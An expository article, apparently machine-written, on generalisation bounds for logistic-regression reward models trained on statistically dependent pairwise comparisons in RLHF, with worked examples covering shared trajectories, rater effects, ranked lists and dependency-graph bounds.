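# Generalisation bounds for logistic regression when training data are statistically dependent

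## Logistic regression on comparisons and the bound for independent data

A generalisation bound is a theorem about the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. In a typical bound, with probability at least 95 per cent over the draw of the training set, the average error on new examples exceeds the average error on the training examples by at most some number that shrinks as the training set grows. Most of the familiar bounds assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same source and none carries information about any other.

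Logistic regression, one of the simplest models to which such bounds apply, predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve. It is currently used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems in which people pick the better of two samples of a system's behaviour. Developers fit a reward model, which scores behaviour, to those choices and then train the system to earn high scores. The reward model's training examples are comparisons, which are rarely independent because the same piece of behaviour appears in many of them and one person may label hundreds.

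Some AI safety researchers want bounds here because a reward model stands in for what people want, and they would like to know in advance how far to trust it. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats purely empirical methods as inadequate for assuring the safety of very powerful systems. It calls for explicit, quantitative guarantees that rest on assumptions anyone can audit, and its open questions include whether "PAC-like generalisation bounds" are possible for reward learning. (PAC means "probably approximately correct", the "with probability 95 per cent, off by at most this much" form above.) *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the related question of how many samples it takes to learn the true reward to a given accuracy, if the data can identify it at all.

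A bound on prediction error would provide only part of that assurance. It would cover new comparisons from the same source as the old ones, but a system trained against the reward model may behave in ways no rater ever saw. One paper on the agenda's reading list is subtitled *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Even the part a bound would provide is incomplete. In 2023, Hwang, Lee and colleagues introduced a reward-learning method called SeqRank in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and wrote in their limitations paragraph that the bound for logistic regression with dependent data was "not fully studied yet".

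### From preferences to logistic regression

Take two trajectories, A and B. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, or a segment of one; for a language model it would be a response to a prompt. A rater, who may be a person or another model, says which of the two is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, gives each trajectory a score s and sets

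P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))].

Only the difference of the scores matters. Add ten to every score and no probability changes.

Now make the score linear. Let φ be a fixed function that turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, its features, and let θ be a list of weights of the same length, so that s(A) = θᵀφ(A). The difference of the scores is then θᵀx, where

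x = φ(A) − φ(B),

and the probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)). That is logistic regression with x as the input, as Hwang and colleagues note when they set up their own analysis. The one peculiarity is that the model needs no intercept. Which trajectory gets the name A is arbitrary, and swapping the names flips the sign of x and the label together, which leaves the fit unchanged.

The bound below applies only when φ is fixed before anyone looks at the comparisons. If the same comparisons also shape φ, the set of possible models is far larger than the set of weight lists, and the bound does not cover it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the same linear reward and explain that for a language model φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pre-trained network. They acknowledge that this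 simplifies practice, because reward training in InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, could adjust φ as well.

Write the label as y = +1 if the rater preferred A and y = −1 if the rater preferred B. The loss on one comparison is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = ln(1 + exp(−y θᵀx)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose φ(A) = (0.6, 0.2), φ(B) = (0.1, 0.4) and θ = (0.8, 0.5). Then x = (0.5, −0.2), the score difference is 0.3, and the model gives A a 57 per cent chance. If the rater does prefer A the loss is 0.554, and if the rater prefers B it is 0.854.

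The risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a new comparison, and the empirical risk R̂(θ) is the average loss on the n training comparisons:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)],  R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Fitting makes R̂ small, but users of the model care about R. The generalisation gap, R(θ) − R̂(θ), tends to be positive for a fitted model because fitting adjusts the weights to chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

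### A running example

Suppose a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, generates 500 independent trajectories. A laboratory recruits 20 raters and runs the comparisons in 20 rounds. Each round pairs off all 500 trajectories, and one rater judges all 250 pairs. The laboratory draws up the schedule beforehand, without looking at the trajectories, and no pair is compared more than once. This gives n = 5,000 comparisons.

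The bound needs limits on the size of the weights and inputs. Let B be the largest allowed length (Euclidean norm) of θ, and Γ the largest length of any feature difference x. (This B is unrelated to trajectory B.) Only the product BΓ will matter. In the example BΓ = 1, which can be achieved, for instance, by rescaling the features until no difference is longer than 1 and searching only among weight lists no longer than 1.

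With BΓ = 1 every score difference lies between −1 and 1, so every predicted probability lies between 27 and 73 per cent. This limited range sets the scale for reading any bound. A predictor that ignores its input can do no better than give every comparison even odds, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. The lowest loss any model in the class can reach is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313, which requires putting 73 per cent on the right answer every time.

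The risk can reach the floor of 0.313 only if the raters are perfectly predictable. If their labels instead follow a Bradley–Terry model from this class, even the clearest pair splits 73 to 27, and the true weights have a risk of at least 0.582. The useful range is then 0.582 to 0.693, a width of only 0.111.

### What the bound gives

If the n comparisons are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ every θ of length at most B satisfies

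R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ 2BΓ/√n + M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),  where M = ln(1 + exp(BΓ)).

M is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) credits Rademacher bounds for i.i.d. data to a 2002 paper by Bartlett and Mendelson. The bound here is that standard result with the constants for logistic loss filled in.

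We assume for now that the 5,000 comparisons are independent, and set δ = 0.05. Then M = 1.313, the term 2BΓ/√n is 0.028, and the term with M is 0.023, so the gap is at most about 0.051. With 95 per cent confidence, a fitted model with a training loss of 0.60 would have a risk of at most 0.651, which is better than the ln 2 ≈ 0.693 from guessing. If the training loss were above 0.642, adding 0.051 would bring the total past ln 2, and the bound would be vacuous because it would not guarantee that the model does better than a predictor that ignores its input.

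Whether 0.051 is small depends on the lowest achievable loss. It is about an eighth of the range from 0.313 to 0.693, but if the labels are as noisy as the model assumes, the lowest achievable loss is higher and 0.051 is nearly half of the remaining range.

The guarantee holds simultaneously for every weight list of length at most B, so it holds for the fitted one, whether that came from plain minimisation, regularisation, early stopping or any other procedure. For a single θ chosen before the data came in, the term 2BΓ/√n would drop out and the gap would be at most 0.023. The other 0.028 is there because θ is chosen using the data. For the same reason, the analyst has to settle B in advance. If the analyst fits the model first and then sets B to the length of the result, B depends on the data and the stated probability no longer applies.

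With BΓ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between training and expected loss simplifies to 3.61/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. With 90 or fewer independent comparisons, the resulting bound on expected loss is vacuous however well the model fits, because adding 3.61/√n to even the lowest possible training loss, 0.313, gives more than ln 2.

The gap is larger for models that can make more confident predictions. At BΓ = 5, the predicted probabilities can exceed 99 per cent and the floor on the loss falls to 0.007, but the gap for the same 5,000 comparisons rises to 0.228. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so ten features or four thousand give the same gap, provided the lengths stay within B and Γ.

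BΓ can replace the slightly larger constant M, because the loss never reaches zero in this class and its largest and smallest possible values differ by exactly BΓ. This lowers the gap in the example from 0.051 to 0.046, which is too little to change any conclusion. The form with M matches the usual statement for a loss between 0 and M.

A bound on the gap also limits how far the fitted model can fall short of the best one in its class. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights and θ⋆ the weights with the lowest risk. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, split the difference in the standard way:

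R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆) = [R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] + [R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θ⋆)] + [R̂(θ⋆) − R(θ⋆)].

The left bracket is the gap, which is at most 0.051. The middle bracket is at most zero because θ̂ minimises the training loss. The right bracket involves a single model that does not depend on the data, so it has a smaller bound of 0.023. With probability at least 90 per cent, the left and right bounds both hold, and the fitted model's risk is then within 0.074 of the best in the class.

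### Where the proof uses independence

The proof looks at the largest gap over the whole class,

G = max over θ of [R(θ) − R̂(θ)],

which depends on the training set and on nothing else. It shows that G is unlikely to be far above its average, and then that the average is small.

The tool for keeping G near its average is McDiarmid's inequality, which concerns functions that do not depend much on any one of their inputs. Replace a single comparison by another. One term of R̂ changes, by at most M, so R̂ moves by at most M/n for every θ, and G moves by at most M/n too. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

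P(G − E[G] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is the 0.023 in the example. The proof first needs independence here. Zhang and Amini state the inequality for a function of n independent random variables. Without independence, many comparisons can err in the same direction at once, so the small effect of each single replacement is not enough to keep G close to its average.

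That leaves the average of G, and the trick for it is symmetrisation. Imagine a second training set of n fresh comparisons from the same source. Nobody collects it; it exists only in the proof. The risk R(θ) is the expected average loss on this second set, so the average of G is at most the average of

max over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(θ; x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) − ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)],

where the primes mark the fresh comparisons. Now swap comparison number i with its fresh copy. The difference in position i changes sign, but the two sets together have the same distribution as before, so the average stays put. The same goes for swapping any selection of positions. One may therefore toss a fair coin for each position, let εᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly, and multiply the i-th difference by εᵢ without changing the average.

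This step also requires independence. Suppose comparisons 1 and 2 involve the same trajectory. If we swap only comparison 1 for its fresh copy, the first two comparisons in the new set no longer share that trajectory. This changes the distribution of the set, so we can no longer assume that swapping comparisons by coin toss has no effect.

After the coin tosses, the original and the fresh comparisons contribute equally, and the average of G is at most twice

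E[max over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)].

This quantity is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. To compute it, we give every comparison a random sign, find the θ whose losses correlate best with the signs, and average the result over many draws. A class that can match any pattern of signs will also match the chance patterns in a training set. *LEASE* (2024), a paper on learning from a fixed set of preferences, uses the same notion in its reward-model bound to measure the richness of the set of models.

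The logistic loss never changes faster than the score difference, since its slope lies between −1 and 0. By the contraction lemma, a standard result, the complexity of the losses is therefore at most that of the score differences θᵀxᵢ. The maximising θ points along the vector Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ and has length B, so the complexity is at most B/n times the expected length of that vector. The signs εᵢ are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the expected length is at most √(nΓ²) = Γ√n. So the complexity is at most BΓ/√n, and doubling it gives the missing term of the bound, 0.028 in the example.

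The only assumption this last calculation makes about the comparisons is the limit on their length. The only independence it uses is that of the coin tosses, which the proof itself introduces. A proof for dependent data can therefore keep the contraction lemma and the BΓ/√n term, but it must replace McDiarmid's inequality and the swap.

Barreto and colleagues avoid having to find substitutes by treating each rater, rather than each comparison, as one example. Comparisons from the same rater are not independent of each other, so their proof for logistic preference models averages the loss over each rater's comparisons and then follows the same steps. Raters in their set-up are drawn independently, so McDiarmid's inequality and the swap both still apply. The drawback is that the square root in the denominator then contains the number of raters, however many comparisons each of them labelled.

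## What comparisons share and why the independent-data bound then fails

The bound of 0.051 requires 5,000 independent comparisons, but the comparisons in the laboratory example are not independent, because each trajectory appears 20 times and each rater labels 250 pairs. Recent bounds for reward models often assume independence. *VRM* (2026), which analyses a reward model with hidden variables, assumes an i.i.d. preference dataset. The proof in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same two steps that required independence in the standard proof.

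### Shared trajectories

Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* that comparisons sharing a trajectory are dependent, even if the trajectories are independent and the laboratory pairs them at random. In the example, the comparison of A with B shares a trajectory with 38 others, 19 that involve A and 19 that involve B. If A is unusual in some way, this affects all 20 of its feature differences. For independent trajectories, each feature of φ(A) − φ(B) has a correlation of one half with the same feature of φ(A) − φ(C), because A contributes half of the variance of each.

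Kadıoğlu and colleagues found that two earlier analyses of learning from pairs had used Rademacher bounds for independent data. Those bounds hold only if each item appears in just one pair. With 500 trajectories, that would leave at most 250 comparisons, for which the bound on the gap is 0.228 instead of 0.051. This still does not account for the raters.

Segments can also overlap. Hwang and colleagues show raters fixed-length segments from a replay buffer, the store of an agent's past behaviour. Two 50-step segments that start ten steps apart in the same episode share 40 steps. If a segment's score is the sum of its step rewards, and those rewards are uncorrelated with equal variance, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who labelled the segments as separate trajectories would miss this correlation.

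### Ranked lists

A developer may ask a rater to rank K responses to a prompt, rather than compare one pair at a time, and then extract all K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons from the ranking. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. These comparisons are always consistent with one another, because if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A also ranks above C.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study such lists under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model treats a ranking as the order of arrival in a race, where each item's finishing time is random, independent of the others, and shorter on average for better items. Two pairs with no item in common are independent because they depend on separate finishing times, but pairs that share an item are dependent. For example, if A, B and C are equally good, A beats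 C with probability 1/2, but this rises to 2/3 once we know that A beat B. A list of k items therefore splits into only ⌊k/2⌋ independent pairs, so a list of nine responses gives four independent pairs out of 36 possible pairs.

The remaining 32 pairs still carry information. In simulations with 1,024 items, Hajek and colleagues compared full rankings with the same rankings cut into disjoint pairs. Using only the disjoint pairs made the mean squared error in the scores about four times as large when all items were equally good, and about six times as large when quality varied widely. They also analysed a method that keeps every pair, treats them all as independent, and gives each pair from a k-item list the weight 1/(k−1). When items are assigned to raters at random, its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. But the error bound shrinks with the total number of items ranked,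 and a list of nine adds only nine to that total even though it yields 36 pairs.

Treating comparisons as independent is safe only for some kinds of ranking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that it can produce inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data is collected. According to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), the problem arises with partial rankings, which leave the order of some items open. When raters put all k items in order, treating the comparisons as independent works about as well as modelling the whole ranking.

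OpenAI ran into this dependence while building InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank K responses per prompt, with K between four and nine. When the team shuffled all the resulting comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They explained that each response could contribute to K−1 separate updates of the model's weights, and the model already tended to overfit after seeing its data once. The team then put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch as a single element and averaged their losses. This saved computation because the model processed each response only once per pass, and accuracy and loss on validation data were much better. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this grouping as typical practice.

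This remedy changes the training procedure but leaves the data as dependent as before. For the linear model with φ fixed and lists of equal length, it does not change the best weights, because averaging within prompts and then across them gives the same number as averaging over all pairs. It does matter if the lists differ in length. A prompt with nine responses has six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, so it has six times the influence in a shuffled dataset, whereas the two count equally after averaging. In both cases, an analyst cannot set n in the bound to the number of pairs.

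### Raters, inferred labels and chosen queries

A rater who likes fast movement will tend to favour the faster trajectory in all of her 250 pairs. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, describes a common model of this, which adds an unobserved term specific to that rater to each object's score. A rater's tastes have an effect only if they favour some objects over others, because being equally harsh on everything lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged.

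Comparisons can also be dependent when the same person wrote their prompts, since one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per user and kept each user's prompts within a single training, validation or test set.

If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, a developer can add "A over C" to the dataset without asking the rater, as Hwang and colleagues do. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, the rater answers A–B and B–C independently, and the developer adds a label for A–C whenever the two answers form a chain. The chain favours A with probability 0.622² = 0.387 and C with probability 0.378² = 0.143. A therefore wins in 73 per cent of the inferred labels, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of 1. Checking the A–C labels alone would not reveal a problem, even though they add no information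 to the two answers.

Finally, earlier answers may determine what the rater sees next. One version of SeqRank, the method of Hwang and colleagues, keeps the most preferred trajectory so far and compares it with a new one. Similarly, on a larger scale, Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on responses from policies they had already trained against a reward model. Later comparisons then come from a different distribution, which depends on the earlier labels.

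The running example has only two of these problems, reused trajectories and raters who label many pairs.

### Dependence among inputs and among labels

A shared trajectory links the inputs of two comparisons, while a shared rater links their labels. The labels are independent given the inputs if

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ),

so that once we know what each rater saw, one answer tells us nothing about the next. The inputs may overlap in any way at all.

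Kadıoğlu and colleagues make an assumption of this kind. So do Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014) in *Learning from Networked Examples*, which studies examples that share objects. In their model, each object has independent features, and each label depends only on the objects in its own example. They acknowledge that this may fail in some real situations. Without some assumption, though, the examples could be perfectly correlated, and learning would be impossible.

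The condition makes a large difference to what an analyst can prove. Let pᵢ be the true probability that the rater prefers the trajectory listed first in comparison i, and let eᵢ be 1 − pᵢ if the rater does prefer it and −pᵢ otherwise. This residual is the part of the answer that the inputs cannot predict, and the noise in a logistic fit comes from the sum Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ. If the labels are independent given the inputs, the cross terms vanish and the variance of the sum is

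Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

the same expression as for unrelated comparisons. A trajectory can appear 20 times or 200 without adding a term. If one rater's residuals tend to err in the same direction, cross terms appear for every pair of comparisons that she labelled, and each rater in the example has 31,125 such pairs.

Ranked lists and inferred labels clearly break the condition, and so, less obviously, do queries that depend on earlier answers. For example, if the winner of each comparison always appears in the next one, seeing A again reveals that A won. Holding the inputs fixed therefore also fixes every label except the last, which leaves almost no randomness to analyse.

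A shared trajectory can also make labels dependent if φ omits something that affects raters' judgements. Suppose A has a flaw that every rater notices but no feature records. The 20 labels for A will then tend to go against it more often than the features predict. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* represents this with a hidden term for each object. If the hidden terms are independent with variance σ², and the random error in each judgement has variance 1, then the underlying judgements in two comparisons with a common object have a correlation of absolute value σ²/(1 + 2σ²). For σ² = 0.25, that is 0.17. Conditioning on the trajectories themselves, including the flaw, would restore independence, but the probability of a preference would no longer be a logistic function of θᵀx. An analyst who assumes that labels are independent given the features is therefore also assuming that the features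 omit nothing that affects several labels at once.

### How much an average loses

In the extreme case, all 5,000 examples are copies of one comparison. Suppose the pair has a feature difference of length 1, and an indifferent rater picks a winner at random. If that result is recorded 5,000 times, the fitted θ points towards the winner and gives a training loss of 0.313. In a fresh judgement of the same pair, either item is equally likely to win, so the expected loss is the average of 0.313 and 1.313, or 0.813. The independent-data formula puts the gap between training and expected loss below 0.051 with 95 per cent confidence, but the gap here is 0.5 whichever item wins, so the bound always fails.

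Real datasets lie somewhere between copies and independent examples. For a fixed θ, let each comparison's loss have variance v, and let the losses of two comparisons by the same rater have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. With m comparisons per rater and independent raters, the variance of the average is

Var(R̂) = (1/n²) [n v + n(m − 1) ρ v] = (v/n) [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term n·v is the sum of the variances of the individual comparisons. The other term is the sum of the covariances, since each comparison has a covariance of ρv with each of the m − 1 others by the same rater. The factor in square brackets is 1 when ρ = 0 and rises to m when ρ = 1, where all of a rater's comparisons together count as one example.

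With 250 comparisons per rater and an illustrative ρ of 0.03, the factor is 1 + 249 × 0.03 = 8.47, so the 5,000 comparisons estimate the average loss as precisely as about 590 independent ones. Wang and colleagues define effective sample size as the number of i.i.d. examples that would do a particular task equally well, and the task here is estimating one mean. More labels from the same 20 raters would hardly help, because this effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.03, or about 667, however many comparisons they make.

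Shared trajectories add a term to the same sum. If the losses of two comparisons with a trajectory in common have correlation τ, the factor becomes 1 + 249ρ + 38τ. The terms add because a rater in the example never sees the same trajectory twice, so no two comparisons share both a rater and a trajectory. With ρ and τ both at 0.03, the factor is 9.61 and the effective sample size for the variance falls to 520. When the only dependence comes from shared trajectories, τ cannot exceed one half. At that limit the factor is 20 and the effective sample size of the 5,000 comparisons is 250, the number of pairs in a single round.

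A correlation as small as 0.03 can reflect a noticeable difference in taste. In a simplified version of the example, every comparison sets a faster trajectory against a slower one with a feature difference of 1. If half of all potential raters choose the faster one 58.7 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 41.3 per cent of the time, the correlation between two labels from the same rater is 0.03.

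Suppose the weight list that favours speed, θ = 1, is chosen before any data are collected. For a fixed θ, the independent-data bound on the gap was 0.023, with at most a 5 per cent chance of failure. In this population, with 20 raters giving 250 labels each, the gap exceeds 0.023 about 14 per cent of the time. The usual cause is chance in recruitment, since about one panel in eight has 13 or more raters who like speed. If all 5,000 labels had been independent, the gap would have exceeded 0.023 in fewer than one dataset in a thousand.

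### Why the factor does not repair the bound

No theorem justifies replacing 5,000 with 590 in the formula 3.61/√n, so the resulting 0.149 is not a valid bound. Even if it were, it would be wider than the useful range, which is 0.111 for the label noise assumed in the model.

One reason is that ρ depends on θ. Suppose raters agree about smoothness but differ about speed. For a weight list that ignores speed, ρ might be 0.001 and the factor 1.25, giving an effective sample size of about 4,000. For one that uses speed, ρ might be 0.03 and the effective sample size 590. An analyst who measured ρ on a preliminary model without speed would greatly overestimate the effective sample size for a fitted model that relies on it. Fitting makes this worse because it selects weights that lower the training loss. If the 20 raters happen to include an unusually large share who like speed, favouring speed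 lowers that loss. The bound has to cover the largest gap over all weight lists, and the variance at one of them does not limit that gap.

The other reason is that a variance describes the typical size of an error, while the bound requires the probability of a large one. For a single fixed θ, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance to limit that probability. In the example the loss has a range of 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With an effective sample size of 590, the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.021, and with 95 per cent confidence the gap is at most 0.090. This holds as long as ρ is at most 0.03 for that θ, but 0.090 is about four times the 0.023 that independent data would give, and the result covers only one of infinitely many weight lists.

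A valid replacement for the independent-data bound has to use more than a single summary number. It can use the pattern of sharing, for instance through a dependency graph, which joins any two comparisons that may depend on each other. Alternatively, it can treat whole groups of comparisons as the independent units.

### What counts as a new comparison

The risk concerns a new comparison, and with dependent data the analyst has to specify what is new about it. It could be a new pair drawn from the same 500 trajectories, a comparison between unrated trajectories, or a judgement by someone outside the panel of 20. These targets lead to different bounds, even with the same data.

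The raters have judged 4 per cent of the 124,750 possible pairs among 500 trajectories. If the laboratory only wants to predict the rest, it can treat the trajectories as fixed, and their peculiarities are then part of what the model should learn. In the model used by Kadıoğlu and colleagues, the pairs are independent random draws, so once the features are fixed the comparisons are i.i.d. and the ordinary bound applies to further random pairs of the same items, although they write that fixing the features does not remove the dependence between labels. In the running example the pairs are not quite independent, because every trajectory must appear exactly once in each round.

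For this target, reusing responses can help. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model with an estimator that learns each pair's preference separately, when every pair of K responses is labelled equally often. The reward model pools the K − 1 comparisons that involve each response. The bound on the worst error is larger by a factor of order √K for the other estimator, which cannot pool comparisons. This advantage depends on the assumption that a single score per response explains the preferences.

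A reward model usually has to score trajectories created after the raters finished their work. The 500 trajectories are therefore a sample, and judging each one 20 times does not make the sample larger. The raters can be treated as fixed if the laboratory only wants to predict the judgments of the same panel, with each member judging the same share of the new comparisons. The panel's excess of raters who prefer speed is then part of the target, so it does no harm. This works only if raters' tastes are stable, because a rater who labels 50 pairs carelessly one afternoon still produces dependent errors.

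To make claims about people beyond the panel, the analyst must treat the raters as a sample too, and there are only 20 of them. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much accuracy reward models lose on new raters. They divided their raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of raters in the remaining group with 69.6 per cent. The loss is small, but the raters came from a team of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions, so the result applies to similar recruits and may not hold for the public.

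The table shows which kinds of sharing an analyst must allow for under each target. The entries hold when tastes are steady, pairing is random, and new raters come from the same population as the old ones.

| What the comparisons share | New pairs, same trajectories and raters | New trajectories, same raters | New trajectories, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trajectory, or overlapping segments | No | Yes | Yes |
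| A rater's tastes | No | No | Yes |
| One ranked list | Yes, through the labels | Yes | Yes |
| Answers from which other labels are inferred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier answers that decide later queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three targets keep the source of the trajectories the same. If that also changes, the model's accuracy depends on how well the old comparisons cover the new ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measured this with a linear score on fixed features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. A measure of how well the training comparisons connect to the test comparisons helped explain the models' performance beyond the effect of the size of their score differences. Two of the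 datasets consist mainly of safety-related comparisons, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. A bound computed on either safety dataset would not have revealed this mismatch.

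## Computing a bound from a dependency graph

A dependency graph has one vertex for each comparison and an edge between any two comparisons that may depend on each other. The analyst covers the graph with weighted groups of comparisons, with no edges inside any group. The smallest total weight of such a cover is called χ_f, and replacing the sample size n with n/χ_f in the bound for independent data gives the bound for dependent data. The calculation needs only the collection schedule, which lists who compares what, so the analyst can do it before any rater has labelled a pair.

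### Drawing the graph

In a dependency graph, any two disjoint groups of comparisons with no edge between them must be independent. In the running example, each comparison is determined by two trajectories, one rater's tastes and some noise specific to that judgement. If all of these are independent of one another, two groups with no trajectory or rater in common are independent too. An edge should therefore join any two comparisons that share a trajectory or, if the raters count as a random sample, a rater.

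Checking the comparisons two at a time is not enough, although some papers, including *Equitable Colorings of Vertex-Weighted Graphs* (Barman and Viswanathan, 2026), state the rule that way. Suppose raters label by tossing fair coins, and the laboratory keeps a batch of three labels only if the first-listed trajectory won an even number of times. Any two labels in a kept batch are independent, so the graph has no edges under the pairwise rule, even though any two of the labels determine the third.

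Zhang and Amini note that a dataset can have many valid dependency graphs, and that the graph joining every comparison to every other is valid for any data. When dependence is in doubt, it is safer to draw the edge, because an unnecessary edge can only make the bound larger, while omitting an edge assumes independence and the bound may fail if that assumption is wrong.

### Covering the graph with independent sets

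An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges among them, so the comparisons in it are independent. The chromatic number χ is the smallest number of independent sets into which the graph can be divided. For the fractional chromatic number χ_f, a comparison can also belong partly to several sets. Each set gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of the sets containing each comparison must add up to 1. χ_f is the smallest possible total weight.

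Five comparisons in a ring show the difference: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. Each shares a trajectory with the next, so an independent set can contain at most two of them. An ordinary division therefore needs three sets, and the five comparisons count as 5/3 independent ones. The weighted version uses all five independent sets of size two. Each comparison is in exactly two of these sets, so giving each set a weight of one half covers each comparison with a total weight of one. The set weights sum to 2.5, so the five comparisons count as 5/2.5 = 2 independent ones.

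The ratio n/χ_f is the weighted average size of the sets in the best cover, so it cannot exceed the size of the largest independent set. It is an effective sample size for the guarantee, whereas the earlier figure of 590 applied to the variance of a single average.

Finding χ_f exactly is NP-hard for general graphs, as *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) points out, so no known method is fast on every large graph. An analyst rarely needs the exact value. A clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to one another, and no independent set can contain two of them, so

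largest clique ≤ χ_f ≤ χ ≤ Δ + 1,

where Δ is the maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any one vertex. Any cover by independent sets also gives a valid bound if its total weight replaces χ_f. A clumsy cover makes the bound looser but does not make it wrong.

When comparisons share only trajectories, the number of independent sets needed has a tighter upper limit than Δ + 1. London, Huang and Getoor (2013), in *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations*, use a different graph, with a vertex for each item (here, a trajectory) and an edge for each pair compared. If edges that meet are given different colours, the comparisons of each colour form an independent set. By Vizing's 1964 theorem, r + 1 colours are enough if the most frequently compared item appears in r comparisons and no pair repeats. The Δ + 1 limit can be as high as 2r − 1, almost twice as large.

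### Janson's inequality

In 2004, Svante Janson extended Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tail bound for sums of independent bounded variables, to variables with a dependency graph. If each variable Xᵢ lies in an interval of length cᵢ, then

P(Σᵢ Xᵢ − E[Σᵢ Xᵢ] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (χ_f Σᵢ cᵢ²)).

With no edges, χ_f is 1 and this is Hoeffding's inequality again.

The proof is easiest to follow with the 20 rounds of the running example, when trajectories are the only link between comparisons. No trajectory appears twice in a round, so each round is an independent set of 250. Fix a weight list θ and let S_r be the total loss in round r minus its expected value. The usual route to a tail bound goes through the average of exp(s Σ S_r) for a positive number s. The exponential function is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

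exp(s Σ S_r) = exp((1/20) Σ 20s S_r) ≤ (1/20) Σ exp(20s S_r).

Each term on the right involves only one round, whose 250 losses are independent and lie between 0 and M. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the term's expected value by exp((20s)² × 250M²/8), which equals exp(20 × s² × 5,000M²/8). The exponent is 20 times what it would be for 5,000 independent losses, where the bound would be exp(s² × 5,000M²/8). Choosing the best s puts this factor of 20 into the denominator of Janson's inequality. If the sets are unequal or the weights are fractional, suitably chosen proportions replace 1/20 in the averaging, and the result has the same form.

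The argument does not depend on how the rounds relate to each other. If all 20 were exact copies of one round, their average would be no more accurate than a single round, and the factor of 20 would be necessary. For one θ fixed in advance, the bound on the gap is 0.102, compared with 0.023 for independent data.

### From one weight list to all of them

Bounding the gap for a fitted model requires bounding G, the largest gap over all weight lists, but G is not a sum. In 2005, Nicolas Usunier, Massih-Reza Amini and Patrick Gallinari bounded G by handling each independent set separately. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so G is at most a weighted sum of terms that each involve one independent set. McDiarmid's inequality applies within each set, and so does the coin-toss swap that failed when two comparisons shared a trajectory.

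This leads to the fractional Rademacher complexity,

(1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ E[max over θ of Σ εᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)],

where the inner sum runs over the comparisons in set j, wⱼ is that set's weight and the εᵢ are random signs. It differs from the ordinary complexity in that each set can pick its own best θ, and this freedom makes it larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every θ is at most twice this complexity plus M√(χ_f ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

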